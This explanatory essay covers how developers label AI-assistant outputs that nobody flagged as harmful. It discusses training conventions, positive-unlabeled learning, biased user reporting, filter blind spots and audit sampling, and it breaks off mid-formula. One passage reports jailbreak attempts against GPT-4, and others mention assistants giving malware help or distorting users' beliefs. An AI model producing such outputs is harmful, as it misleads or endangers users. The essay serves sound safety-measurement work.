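# How safety training should treat model outputs that no one flagged as harmful

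## What "unflagged" can mean, and three ways to count it

Companies that run AI assistants log what their models write, and a small part of each log is flagged. A flag records a judgment, by a user, a reviewer or an automatic filter, that an output is harmful. To make later systems safer, developers use these logs to train harm classifiers, which predict whether a text is harmful, to fine-tune the assistant, and to measure how often it misbehaves. Most of this work needs a label or a weight for every output, including the great majority that no one flagged, so developers have to decide what a missing flag means. They could treat the output as acceptable, treat its status as unknown, or count the missing flag as weak evidence of safety, worth less than a reviewer's verdict.

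The choice matters even though most unflagged outputs are harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Only 3.4 percent of the samples drawn at random from the company's production traffic received any "undesired" label. A developer who called all of that traffic safe would be right more than 96 percent of the time, but every mistake would be a harmful text labeled safe, and those rare texts are the ones the developer most needs to label correctly.

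### Four histories behind the same zero

A typical dataset has one column for flags, with a 1 for flagged outputs and a 0 for the rest. An output can get a 0 in at least four ways: nobody looked at it, a user read it and did not complain, an automatic filter scored it below a threshold, or a reviewer read it and passed it. How informative the 0 is depends on how much the probability of going unflagged differs between harmful and harmless outputs. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the 0 provides almost no information about whether the output is harmful.

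If nobody saw an output and no filter scored it, its chance of getting a zero is 1 whether or not it is harmful, so the zero isn't evidence either way. The best available estimate of its chance of being harmful is the rate of harm among all unseen outputs, which can differ enormously from the rate among outputs people examined. Markov and colleagues had annotators label both random samples and samples that a classifier had picked out as suspicious or uncertain. About 40 percent of the picked samples received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 percent of the random ones.

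Some unflagged outputs never reach the dataset. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, says the company removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days but may keep flagged ones for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company train its safety team's models on flagged conversations, but allowed training on other conversations only if the user had reported them or opted in. Under rules like these, a dataset retains most flagged conversations, while its unflagged ones come disproportionately from users who agreed to share them.

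Silence from a user who did read the output is worth a little more, but not much, since users hardly ever rate anything. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on roughly 200, or 0.6 percent. When the researchers had a language model read the users' follow-up messages for sentiment, about 7 percent of turns came out negative. Most of the displeasure had left no trace in the rating buttons. (The displeasure was mostly about code that did not work, so these figures bear on how often people complain, and not on how often outputs do harm.)

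Suppose 2 percent of the outputs in a log are harmful, and users complain about 0.6 percent of the harmless outputs and 6 percent of the harmful ones. If nobody complained about an output, the chance that it is harmful falls from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

Even that assumes that harm provokes complaints, which is doubtful. Someone who asks for a harmful text and gets it has no reason to object. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared the toxicity of user messages in two public chat collections and found slightly more of it around positive feedback than in randomly sampled messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to do so received thumbs up at a rate above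 the baseline. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below the baseline only where a distorted value judgment or action had already happened, and users in those cases often expressed regret. Users chose whether to rate, so none of this measures users in general, but it fits the idea that users complain about the harm they notice. The complaints they do make are also imprecise. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed toward coarse accept-or-reject judgments, so a developer can't tell a dangerous answer from a merely useless one.

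With an automatic filter, what "unflagged" means depends on the threshold. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled a dataset of real user prompts to the chatbot Vicuna. To save labor, they ran the prompts through Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer, and labeled every text that scored below roughly 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 as non-toxic without reading it. This covered 4,668 of the first 7,599 texts. In a trial batch that people had read in full, the same cutoff missed 1 of 48 toxic texts. If that rate held, and about 7 percent of all 7,599 texts were toxic, as in the trial, then about 11 of the 4,668 unread texts were toxic. The evidence for that miss rate is thin, since a filter that misses 5 percent of toxic texts would still miss at most 1 of 48 in about three trials out of ten. Still, a score under that cutoff is good evidence that a prompt is harmless.

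At 0.7, the threshold its makers recommended, the same scorer caught only 2.7 percent of the toxic prompts in the human-annotated part of the test set. A zero at that setting is about as informative as a zero assigned without any check, and a dataset that records only "not flagged by the filter" does not distinguish the two. Developers also often choose thresholds for reasons unrelated to what a zero means. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations and recommends that each team set the threshold according to how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, two automatic tools supply the toxicity labels, one with a cutoff of 0.1 and the other with a cutoff internal to OpenAI's filter.

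A reviewer's pass is the strongest evidence of the four, because somebody read the text with a policy in mind and found nothing wrong, but it is not proof. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck prompts their annotators had labeled non-toxic and catch toxic ones they had overlooked. Markov and colleagues periodically trained models on one half of their data and used them to look for suspect labels in the other half. When more than 30 percent of the suspect labels they audited were wrong, they had the whole suspect group relabeled.

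### The three conventions

The three readings of a missing flag can be written as exact training rules. Let f(x) be the probability of harm that a classifier assigns to an output x. Each training example adds a penalty, and training adjusts the classifier to make the total penalty small. The penalty for a flagged output is −log f(x), which is close to zero when the classifier is confident of harm and grows without limit as f(x) approaches zero. The three readings differ in the penalty they assign to unflagged outputs.

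| Convention | What an unflagged output counts as | Penalty for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | A confirmed harmless example | −log(1 − f(x)) |
| Discounted | A harmless example with reduced weight γ, between 0 and 1 | −γ log(1 − f(x)) |
| Unknown | An example with no label | None, in the simplest version |

*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) describes these penalties for a similar problem in image tagging, and calls them "assume negative", "weak assume negative" and "ignore unobserved". Each training image came with one correct tag, and a missing tag could mean either that the object wasn't in the picture or that no one had recorded it. Assuming negative is right for almost all the missing tags, because most possible tags don't apply to a typical picture. Yet the few wrong assumptions significantly reduced performance in the paper's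 experiments, which shows that a small share of wrong labels isn't always harmless. The experiments were on images, so they don't establish how far this applies to harmful text.

By default, practitioners treat unflagged outputs as acceptable, partly because they can then use any standard training method without changes. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), a survey of methods for data of this kind, calls this the simplest and most naive assumption, and adds that practitioners often make it even though it obviously does not hold. The survey compares such data to medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed. A patient whose record does not mention diabetes may be healthy or may never have been tested.

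The unknown convention accepts that ambiguity and treats unflagged outputs as unlabeled. But if a classifier is trained only on flagged outputs, with no penalty for its predictions on unflagged ones, it can reach a perfect score by calling everything harmful. The developer needs either some outputs known to be harmless, such as those a reviewer read and passed, or a positive-unlabeled (PU) learning method, which learns from the unlabeled outputs as a mixture of harmful and harmless texts.

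Discounting falls between the two. At γ = 1 it is identical to the acceptable convention, and at γ = 0 it produces the same useless classifier that calls everything harmful. At values in between, each wrong label counts for less, but a harmful output that nobody flagged still trains the classifier to treat such outputs as acceptable.

A developer can use more than one convention in the same log, counting outputs that a reviewer passed as acceptable and outputs that nobody saw as unknown. This requires the log to record whether each output was reviewed, which a single column with a zero for every unflagged output doesn't do.

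The conventions also apply beyond classifiers. In fine-tuning the assistant, accepting an unflagged output means training the model to write more like it, discounting means training on it with a smaller weight, and treating it as unknown means leaving it out until someone has checked it. Developers who filter a body of training text can likewise keep a document, down-weight it or hold it back. In evaluation, the labels serve as the answer key, so a classifier that correctly flags a harmful but unflagged output is marked down for a false positive if the key lists that output as acceptable. OpenAI suggests that developers use the results of its moderation models to filter content, route requests for review and act against accounts. A classifier trained on past flags can therefore affect which outputs people review later.

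### Prevalence, coverage and the harm that remains

Three quantities describe how much a log's flags have missed. Prevalence, π, is the share of all outputs that are harmful. Flag coverage, c, is the share of harmful outputs that someone or something flagged. The residual harm rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Developers most want to know this rate before deciding what a zero in the log means.

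Suppose a log holds 100,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are harmful. Users and filters refer 1,000 outputs for review, and nobody reviews the other 99,000. The reviewers find 600 of the referred outputs harmful and flag them. They pass the other 400, which are harmless. A referred output counts as flagged only if a reviewer finds it harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and flagged | 600 | 0 | 600 |
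| Reviewed and passed | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Never reviewed | 1,400 | 97,600 | 99,000 |
| All outputs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is 2 percent and coverage is 600 out of 2,000, or 30 percent. The residual harm rate follows from these two numbers as long as no flag is false. Harmful outputs make up a share π of the log, and a fraction 1 − c of them escaped the flags, so harmful unflagged outputs are a share π(1 − c) of everything. Flagged outputs are a share πc, which leaves 1 − πc unflagged. Dividing one by the other gives

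residual harm rate = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc).

In the example, this is 0.014 / 0.994, or about 1.4 percent, because 1,400 of the 99,400 unflagged outputs are harmful. A few false flags would barely change the rate. If the reviewers had also wrongly flagged 400 harmless outputs, it would have risen from 1.408 to 1.414 percent.

Labeling every unflagged output acceptable would make 98.6 percent of this log's labels correct, but it would mislabel the 70 percent of harmful outputs that no one flagged. Whenever coverage is below one half, most of the harmful outputs in a log are unflagged, whether harm is common or rare. Coverage is also an average, and some kinds of harmful output may be much more likely to be flagged than others.

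A developer with a real log sees much less than the table shows, and can learn only the product πc from the flags, here 0.6 percent of outputs. Bekker and Davis point out that labels can be scarce because positive cases are rare or because they are rarely labeled, and that the data alone cannot separate the two explanations. A flag rate of 0.6 percent fits the example, but it fits equally well a log with a prevalence of 0.6 percent and perfect coverage, where every unflagged output is harmless, and a log with a prevalence of 6 percent and coverage of 10 percent, where 5.4 percent of unflagged outputs are harmful. The developer needs further assumptions or more reviewing to tell these apart.

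The column headed "Harmful" is also an idealization, because an output is harmful only under some policy. Markov and colleagues note that "I will kill you" counts as violent content in their scheme but may be unobjectionable in fiction. Ovalle and colleagues had to filter ten public benchmarks for agreement with their own policy before comparing their classifier with others. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained under other definitions of the label all improved after further training under the study's own definition. Reviewers applying the same policy also disagree. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual review of a sample of its own safety classifier's apparent errors, which traced a substantial share to benchmark labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong, including prompts marked safe that the classifier had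 defensibly flagged. The 2,000 harmful outputs in the example are best understood as those that careful reviewers would call harmful under the policy in force. If the policy changes, prevalence and coverage change with it, and an output that a reviewer rightly passed last year may need another review.

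## Why some harmful outputs are flagged and others are not

In the example log, the developer can study only the 600 harmful outputs that were flagged. Whether these resemble the 1,400 that no one flagged depends on why the 600 were flagged.

PU learning describes this with the flagging propensity, e(x), which is the chance that a harmful output with features x gets a flag:

e(x) = P(flag | x, harmful).

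The features can be anything the log records about an output, such as its wording, language or topic. Flag coverage, c, is the average of e(x) over all harmful outputs. A coverage of 30 percent could mean that every harmful output had a 30 percent chance of being flagged, or that some were nearly certain to be flagged and others had no chance.

Before a harmful output is flagged, a user usually has to read it, recognize the harm and report it, and then a reviewer has to agree. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a similar example, in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The propensity in that example is the chance that a patient gets the test multiplied by the chance that the doctor stores the result. For a harmful output, the propensity is the product of the chances at each step,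 so it is low if any one of them is low.

### What the propensity can depend on

The simplest assumption, called SCAR ("selected completely at random"), is that e(x) equals c for every harmful output. A company would satisfy it by drawing outputs at random and having careful reviewers read each one. To reach 30 percent coverage that way, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the example log, but they actually read 1,000. A referral process that efficient must be responding to some feature of the outputs, and SCAR holds only if all harmful outputs show that feature equally.

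SCAR is attractive because it makes flagged outputs a fair sample of harmful ones. If no flag is false, the mix of features among flagged outputs is

P(x | flagged) = e(x) P(x | harmful) / c,

and when e(x) = c, the two cancel. When they differ, the sample is skewed. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful outputs contain abusive language and the other 1,000 are polite, such as calm instructions for a fraud. If 54 percent of the abusive outputs get flags and only 6 percent of the polite ones do, the log has 540 + 60 = 600 flags and coverage is still 30 percent. But 90 percent of the flagged outputs are abusive, compared with half of all harmful outputs, and about two thirds of the harmful outputs that escaped are polite. A classifier trained on these flags would mostly see abuse.

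This second situation fits a weaker assumption, called "selected at random", in which the propensity varies but depends only on recorded features. Here that feature is the wording, which is in the log. The name is misleading, since the selection can be very lopsided. Bekker and Davis point out that a developer who understands the labeling process can build it into training and still get an unbiased classifier, while one who doesn't has to make further assumptions.

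Sometimes the propensity depends on things the log doesn't contain. Suppose an assistant gives the same wrong drug dose to a nurse and to a patient. The nurse spots the error and reports it, and the patient takes the drug. The log shows two identical outputs and doesn't record who read them. The developer could still estimate an average propensity for that text, but it would hold only for that mix of readers, and would fall if the product moved from hospitals to the general public. The flags would also come mainly from cases where somebody caught the mistake, which probably did the least damage. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that the "selected at random" assumption fails when labeling depends on unobserved variables. It also calls this the most general assumption that PU learning makes, so methods in this field offer little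 help when flagging depends on an unrecorded reader.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, expected SCAR to fail in most real datasets, because people tend to label the cases that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. Research on how people report content suggests that this is right, and that some of the reasons people do or don't report something are never logged.

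### Who reports, and what

*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) reports five preregistered experiments, each with 310 to 320 Americans. Participants read a news excerpt followed by 48 mock comments, half of them abusive and half mildly critical, and clicked a flag icon under any comment they found offensive and would normally report. The abuse was blatant and included calls to hang a party's supporters. In the first four experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side of a dispute, and the researchers used the same wording for both sides, changing only the target. In the fifth, participants saw comments about both sides in one feed.

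| Dispute | Abuse of own side that participants flagged | Abuse of other side that participants flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 1.31 |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 1.27 |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 1.37 |
| Abortion, one side per feed | 65.4% | 53.7% | 1.63 |
| Abortion, both sides in one feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 1.17 |

According to the paper's abstract, participants were 17 to 63 percent "more likely" to flag abuse aimed at their own side, but those figures are increases in odds. The probability of flagging rose by 7 to 22 percent. The increase also differed by party in the first experiment, where Republicans flagged 54.9 percent of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8 percent of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged about 46 percent of each.

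SCAR fails here because the chance of a flag depended on whether the reader belonged to the group under attack. With equal numbers of readers from each side, the biases would partly cancel, but on a forum where one side dominates, abuse of the minority would get fewer flags. Still, this bias is small compared with the amount of abuse that went unflagged regardless of its target. Participants were paid, had just read instructions about flagging, and had a flagging icon under every comment, yet they left 40 to 53 percent of the abuse unflagged. They flagged only 1 to 4 percent of mere criticism, so they could clearly tell it apart from abuse.

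People report much less harmful content outside the laboratory. Enock and colleagues cite a 2022 or 2023 figure from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that only 20 percent of the country's internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. The Lisbon Council's *Children Aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* summarizes Ofcom data published in May 2026, in which 12 percent of children who came across harmful content used the platform's reporting tool and 47 percent ignored the content or scrolled past it. Both figures depend on what people remember doing and what they regard as harmful. They leave out harmful content that people did not recognize as harmful, so the share of all harmful content that people report is presumably even lower.

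In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) asked 25 social media users why they flag posts. Most belonged to marginalized groups, and all had flagged something in the past month. Few had consulted the platform's rules. They went by their own sense of right and wrong, then picked the closest category in the menu. More than half thought every user had a duty to flag, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Others wanted to protect their children or friends, or flagged because a friend asked them to, and one admitted that he might do so without looking at the post.

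Participants who didn't flag harmful posts complained about the effort and the confusing categories. One had received abusive private messages after speaking out against a post and flagging it. The most common complaint was that platforms seemed to ignore them, so some flagged only posts they expected the platform to remove. One woman thought a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying should come down, but she didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as opinion. If many users reason this way, flags will be concentrated on the kinds of harm that a platform already acts on, and a developer who looks at the flags will conclude that those are the kinds that occur. Her expectation wasn't unreasonable. In the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17 Year Olds*, also based on Ofcom data, the share of children's reports that led to removal fell from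 41 to 27 percent after new UK safety duties took effect, even though platforms more often told children that they would look into their reports.

Because the interviews included only people who flag, they can't show why others never do.

### When only one person sees the output

All of this evidence concerns public posts, which have many readers. If each of 500 readers independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a post, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. Readers of the same post tend to think alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a large audience still makes a report much more likely. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so with the same 1 percent chance, 99 out of 100 harmful answers would go unreported.

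Someone reading a private answer also has fewer reasons to report it. Zhang and colleagues found that people often flag a post to protect others, whereas they may block an account mainly to protect themselves. Nobody else will come across a private answer, and no friend is asking for help getting it removed. A user who dislikes the answer can close the window instead of reporting it.

Some harmful outputs may go unflagged because the user wanted them. Levy and Robinson (2022) make a related distinction in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, which discusses how to detect child abuse on encrypted messaging services. Where an adult is grooming a child, they suggest software on the child's device that warns the child and encourages a report. Where offenders exchange illegal images with each other, they expect the offenders to run modified software that doesn't report accurately.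 A person who asks a chatbot for working malware and gets it is in much the same position as those offenders, because the only person who sees the output is the one who wanted it. A user whom a chatbot insults is more like the child and may well complain. The probability of a flag could therefore be moderate for rudeness and close to zero for help with a crime, even if a reviewer would call both harmful.

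In published data, users rate few chatbot messages and rarely flag harm. In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website where visitors could rate each message. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that visitors rated around 5 to 6 percent of messages. The breakdown in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) adds up to slightly more, 6.6 percent for the smaller version of the model and 7.0 percent for the larger, and over half of those ratings were likes. Users marked 0.04 percent of the smaller version's messages (about 6 of 15,088) and 0.16 percent of the larger version's (about 15 of 9,197) as rude or inappropriate.

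The paper reports these two figures as evidence on safety in deployment, but any flag rate depends on both how common harmful messages are and what share of them users flag. If users marked only one rude message in twenty, 3.2 percent of the larger version's messages were rude. Meta's researchers asked paid crowdworkers to check the feedback on the smaller version, and the crowdworkers agreed with 70 percent of the likes and 79 percent of the dislikes. But they looked only at messages that users had rated, so the check could not detect harmful messages that users had left unrated.

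More recent figures are lower. In the 2025 data from Google's internal coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found ratings on 0.6 percent of turns, and about 2 percent of conversations contained any rating. They attribute the low rates to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The roughly tenfold gap shows that a propensity to rate measured on one product can't be applied to another. It isn't evidence that people have become less willing to rate, because visitors trying out a novel chatbot and engineers with a job to finish are very different users.

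Asking users directly produces more answers, but not necessarily franker ones. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer questioned people who had just used a chatbot. Many gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but ratings inferred from what the same users said in the interview varied more and included a significant fraction of 1s and 2s.

Users' tendency to give feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions made up a growing share of rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine the cause. One possibility they raise is that as models improved, users had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave other problems as a larger share of the feedback. That share could then grow without any increase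 in harm.

### Filters and their blind spots

Automatic filters avoid many of these problems. They scan every output, don't get tired, and have no stake in the conversation. They also produce most of the labels in some large public datasets. For Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, one million conversations with 25 language models went through OpenAI's moderation service, which scores texts for several kinds of harm. The service flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or about 5 percent. (That includes messages from users, so the share with a flagged model output is smaller.)

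Zheng and colleagues warned that the service's recall, or coverage, may be low, and they expected the dataset to contain more harm than the flags showed. They had read samples and found many potentially harmful conversations without a flag. They then built a small test around 110 toxic messages that one version of the service had missed. The next version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. Because they chose messages that the earlier version had missed, the test exaggerates the service's weakness and can't be used to estimate its recall on ordinary traffic. But the low score suggests that the new version still missed much of the harm that the old one had missed.

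Of the flagged conversations, 62 percent had a flag for sexual content and fewer than 2 percent had one for self-harm. These shares may reflect what people talked about, what the service was good at detecting, or both. The analysis covered five categories (sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm), so an answer that helped with tax fraud would count as unsafe only if it was also flagged in one of them. Zheng and colleagues also tested 50 attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and counted an attempt as successful if the service flagged the model's response. By that measure, 34 percent succeeded against GPT-4, but any harmful response the service missed counted as a failed attempt.

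A filter with a fixed threshold satisfies the "selected at random" assumption because its decision depends only on the text. But its propensity, the probability that it flags a harmful text, is 1 for texts that score above the threshold and 0 for those below. The log therefore contains no flagged examples of the harm that the filter misses, and giving extra weight to the flagged examples can't replace them. User complaints or reviewers' random checks could supply some, provided the people involved don't overlook the same harm.

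Some evidence suggests that a model trained on flagged messages can learn to recognize harm that the flagging service missed. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model, Vicuna-7B, on the top 1,000 flagged messages in each category, along with 1,000 normal messages and some general conversations. On a test made up of messages the service had missed, Vicuna's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, well above the service's own score. The improvement didn't come from the flags alone, because Vicuna already knew a good deal about language and GPT-4 wrote the explanations it trained on. A language model that starts with a broad idea of harm may be less likely to repeat the service's mistakes than a classifier trained only on flags.

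### When flags are a good guide

The best case for relying on flags comes from a platform where people checked them. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) analyzed 10 million abuse reports from Yahoo Answers, a site where members answered each other's questions. Human inspectors verified reported content before deleting it. The number of reports a user filed correlated strongly with the number inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes. Kayes and colleagues concluded that members generally did not misuse the report button, and that a reported post very likely broke the rules. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because it would be just as high if inspectors upheld only a third of each user's reports. But inspection protects a dataset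 built from deleted posts either way, because only upheld reports lead to a deletion.

This is evidence about precision, the share of flags that are correct. Coverage, the share of abusers who get flagged, was much worse on the same site. About 9 percent of the 1.5 million users lost their accounts during the study, and about 40 percent of those suspended had never received a flag. That count leaves out abusers whom neither members nor moderators noticed, so the share of abusers without a flag may have been higher. Abusers went unflagged partly because of where members directed their attention. The researchers found that members' follower networks influenced whom they monitored as well as whose questions they answered, so the chance of a flag depended on who was watching as well as on what someone wrote.

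Verified flags are a sound source of harmful examples for a developer who needs a few thousand definite cases. But even careful reviewers can't find the harmful posts that no one reported if they see only reported ones.

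## Measuring the harm that remains among unflagged outputs

Some common moderation statistics can be mistaken for measures of missed harm. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of moderation methods, lists the "proactive rate", the percentage of violating content that algorithms found before users reported it. Suppose filters produced 570 of the 600 flags in the example log and users produced the other 30. The proactive rate would be 95 percent whether the log held another 14 harmful outputs or another 14,000, because undetected outputs can't be counted. A rise in flags is also hard to interpret. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) notes that an increase in hate speech takedowns could be caused by more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy.

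Finding harm that was missed requires someone to review unflagged content. Halevy and colleagues define prevalence as the share of content that violates the rules and was not caught by enforcement, which is close to the residual harm rate. They say that teams typically measure it on a sample. For AI outputs, this means having reviewers read an audit sample of unflagged outputs and scaling up the result. An audit can also supply the outside estimate of prevalence that PU learning needs.

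### An audit of 500 outputs

Suppose the developer of the example log draws 500 of the 99,400 unflagged outputs at random, and careful reviewers read them all. On average, about 7 will be harmful. That is 1.4 percent, or about 1,390 missed outputs across the full 99,400, so estimated coverage is 600 / (600 + 1,390), or 30 percent.

That is almost exactly right, but the developer can't know this, because another 500 outputs could easily have included 4 harmful ones, or 11. The 95 percent confidence interval for 7 in 500 runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 percent. At the low end, the flags missed about 560 harmful outputs and coverage is 52 percent. At the high end, they missed about 2,840 and coverage is 17 percent. The audit is large enough to rule out that the flags caught nearly all the harmful outputs, but too small to show whether they caught half or a sixth.

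Narrowing the interval takes many reviews when harm is rare. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating a rate to within 20 percent of its value takes 865 random samples if the rate is 10 percent, about 9,500 if it is 1 percent, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1 percent. By the same formula, the example log would need about 6,700 reviews, which would place coverage between roughly 26 and 35 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

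If the reviewers find nothing harmful, the rate could still be well above zero. When a share p of unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of finding no harm in a sample of n outputs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). A clean sample of 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 percent, or almost 600 harmful outputs in this log, so it would show only that the flags had caught about half of the harm or more. A clean sample of 100 is weaker evidence, because at the log's true rate of 1.4 percent, about a quarter of samples that size would contain nothing harmful.

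A random sample of any practical size is of little use for measuring the rarest harms. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled at OpenAI, 0.017 percent contained hateful threats, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,900 prompts to expect to find one. Halevy and colleagues write that prevalence can't measure severe but rare problems such as threats to child safety. They describe a proxy, the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI system's referral. Like the proactive rate, it leaves out any harm that nobody found.

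### A real audit, on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can audit its moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from March to December 2025 for their benchmark, ModerationBench. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions. They disagreed on 31 posts, settled 21 by discussion and left the other 10 to a third researcher. The researchers ultimately judged 2.7 percent of the posts unsafe, while Bluesky had flagged 0.6 percent.

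The paper also gives the precision of Bluesky's moderation on random posts as 1.00 and its recall, or coverage, as 0.12. That recall doesn't quite fit the flag rate, because it would be 0.22 if 27 posts were unsafe and Bluesky correctly flagged 6 of them. Elsewhere the paper reports that 2.4 percent of random posts were unsafe and that Bluesky flagged 0.3 percent. Those figures fit a slightly smaller set of about 988 posts with 24 unsafe posts and 3 flags, which would give a recall of 0.125, matching the published figure.

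On either count, Bluesky missed 21 unsafe posts, so about 2.1 percent of its unflagged posts were unsafe, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.2 percent. Coverage is much less certain because it depends on so few flags. Even if 3 out of 24 is the right count, the interval runs from about 3 to 32 percent. The perfect precision is based on the same few flags. In a separate set of 1,000 flagged posts, balanced across nine kinds of label, the researchers judged only 83.7 percent unsafe.

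In another set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged, 34.6 percent were unsafe, but the researchers chose those posts because they resembled flagged ones. They used a model to turn 40 million posts into vectors, with similar posts close together, and for each of 1,000 flagged posts they picked the nearest unflagged one. The rate applies only to such neighbors, and is about 16 times the rate among unflagged posts in general.

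Searching near flagged posts is a good way to collect missed violations, since 1,000 reviews turned up 346, compared with 21 in the random set. However, it mostly finds harm that looks like what the platform already catches. The result also can't be scaled up to the whole platform, because a post that wasn't the nearest neighbor of any flagged post couldn't be selected.

### Sampling likely violations more heavily

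The gap at OpenAI between random samples (3.4 percent undesired) and classifier-picked ones (about 40 percent) arose in a similar way. Markov and colleagues report that selection raised the rate in every category by a factor of 10 to 22. Hateful threats, for example, rose from 0.03 to 0.67 percent. The team wanted training examples, and the selected samples were better for that purpose. After three rounds of about 2,000 new samples each, a classifier trained on them had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples. But 40 percent would have overstated the harm in the traffic by more than a factor of ten.

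A developer can gain some of this efficiency and still get an unbiased estimate if every unflagged output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Each harmful output in the sample then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 outputs. Outputs with a high chance turn up in more samples but count for less each time, and the two effects cancel. Researchers also use this method, called inverse-probability weighting, to correct for selective review, but they usually have to estimate the probabilities in that case.

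Suppose a classifier scores the unflagged outputs in the example log and places 10,000 of them in a high-risk group. This group contains 1,000 of the 1,400 harmful unflagged outputs. The developer has capacity for 500 reviews and splits them as follows.

| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Reviews | Harmful outputs found, on average | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
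| Low risk | 89,400 | 400 | 300 | 1.3 | 298 |

The weighted estimate averages 1,400, the true number of harmful outputs. The developer would see about 21 harmful outputs in the sample of 500 and, without the weights, would put the residual harm rate at 4.3 percent, about three times the true rate. The weighted estimate is typically off by about 400 outputs, compared with about 520 for a plain random sample of 500. A plain sample would need about 840 reviews to be as accurate.

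Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where each additional harmful output found adds 298 to the estimate. If the classifier learned from past flags, it would also put the harm that flags tend to miss, such as politely worded fraud, in this group. A developer who skipped the group to save money would miss that harm. Chats that users deleted before the sample was drawn also had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

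Wei and colleagues tested this approach on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which 5.9 percent were toxic. They first built a crude filter from ten keywords. It classified nearly 95 percent of the comments correctly but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones. They then estimated how much toxicity the filter had missed, using a better classifier to sort the remaining comments into groups by risk. The best versions needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

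On six Reddit forums, the saving was 15 to 42 percent. The researchers estimated that moderators had removed from 10 percent of personal attacks on r/politics to 84 percent on r/legaladvice. These removal rates are upper limits, because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack, and r/legaladvice also removes many comments for being off topic. The published confidence intervals look too narrow for estimates based on 400 labeled comments per forum. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives a margin of 17 percent around the rate of remaining attacks, although by its own calculation even a 20 percent margin would require about 5,000 labels.

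### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that violates a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which had by then been running for over a year, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The team counts views because a post's audience can range from nobody to a huge number of people.

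A post's chance of selection is proportional to a weight,

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

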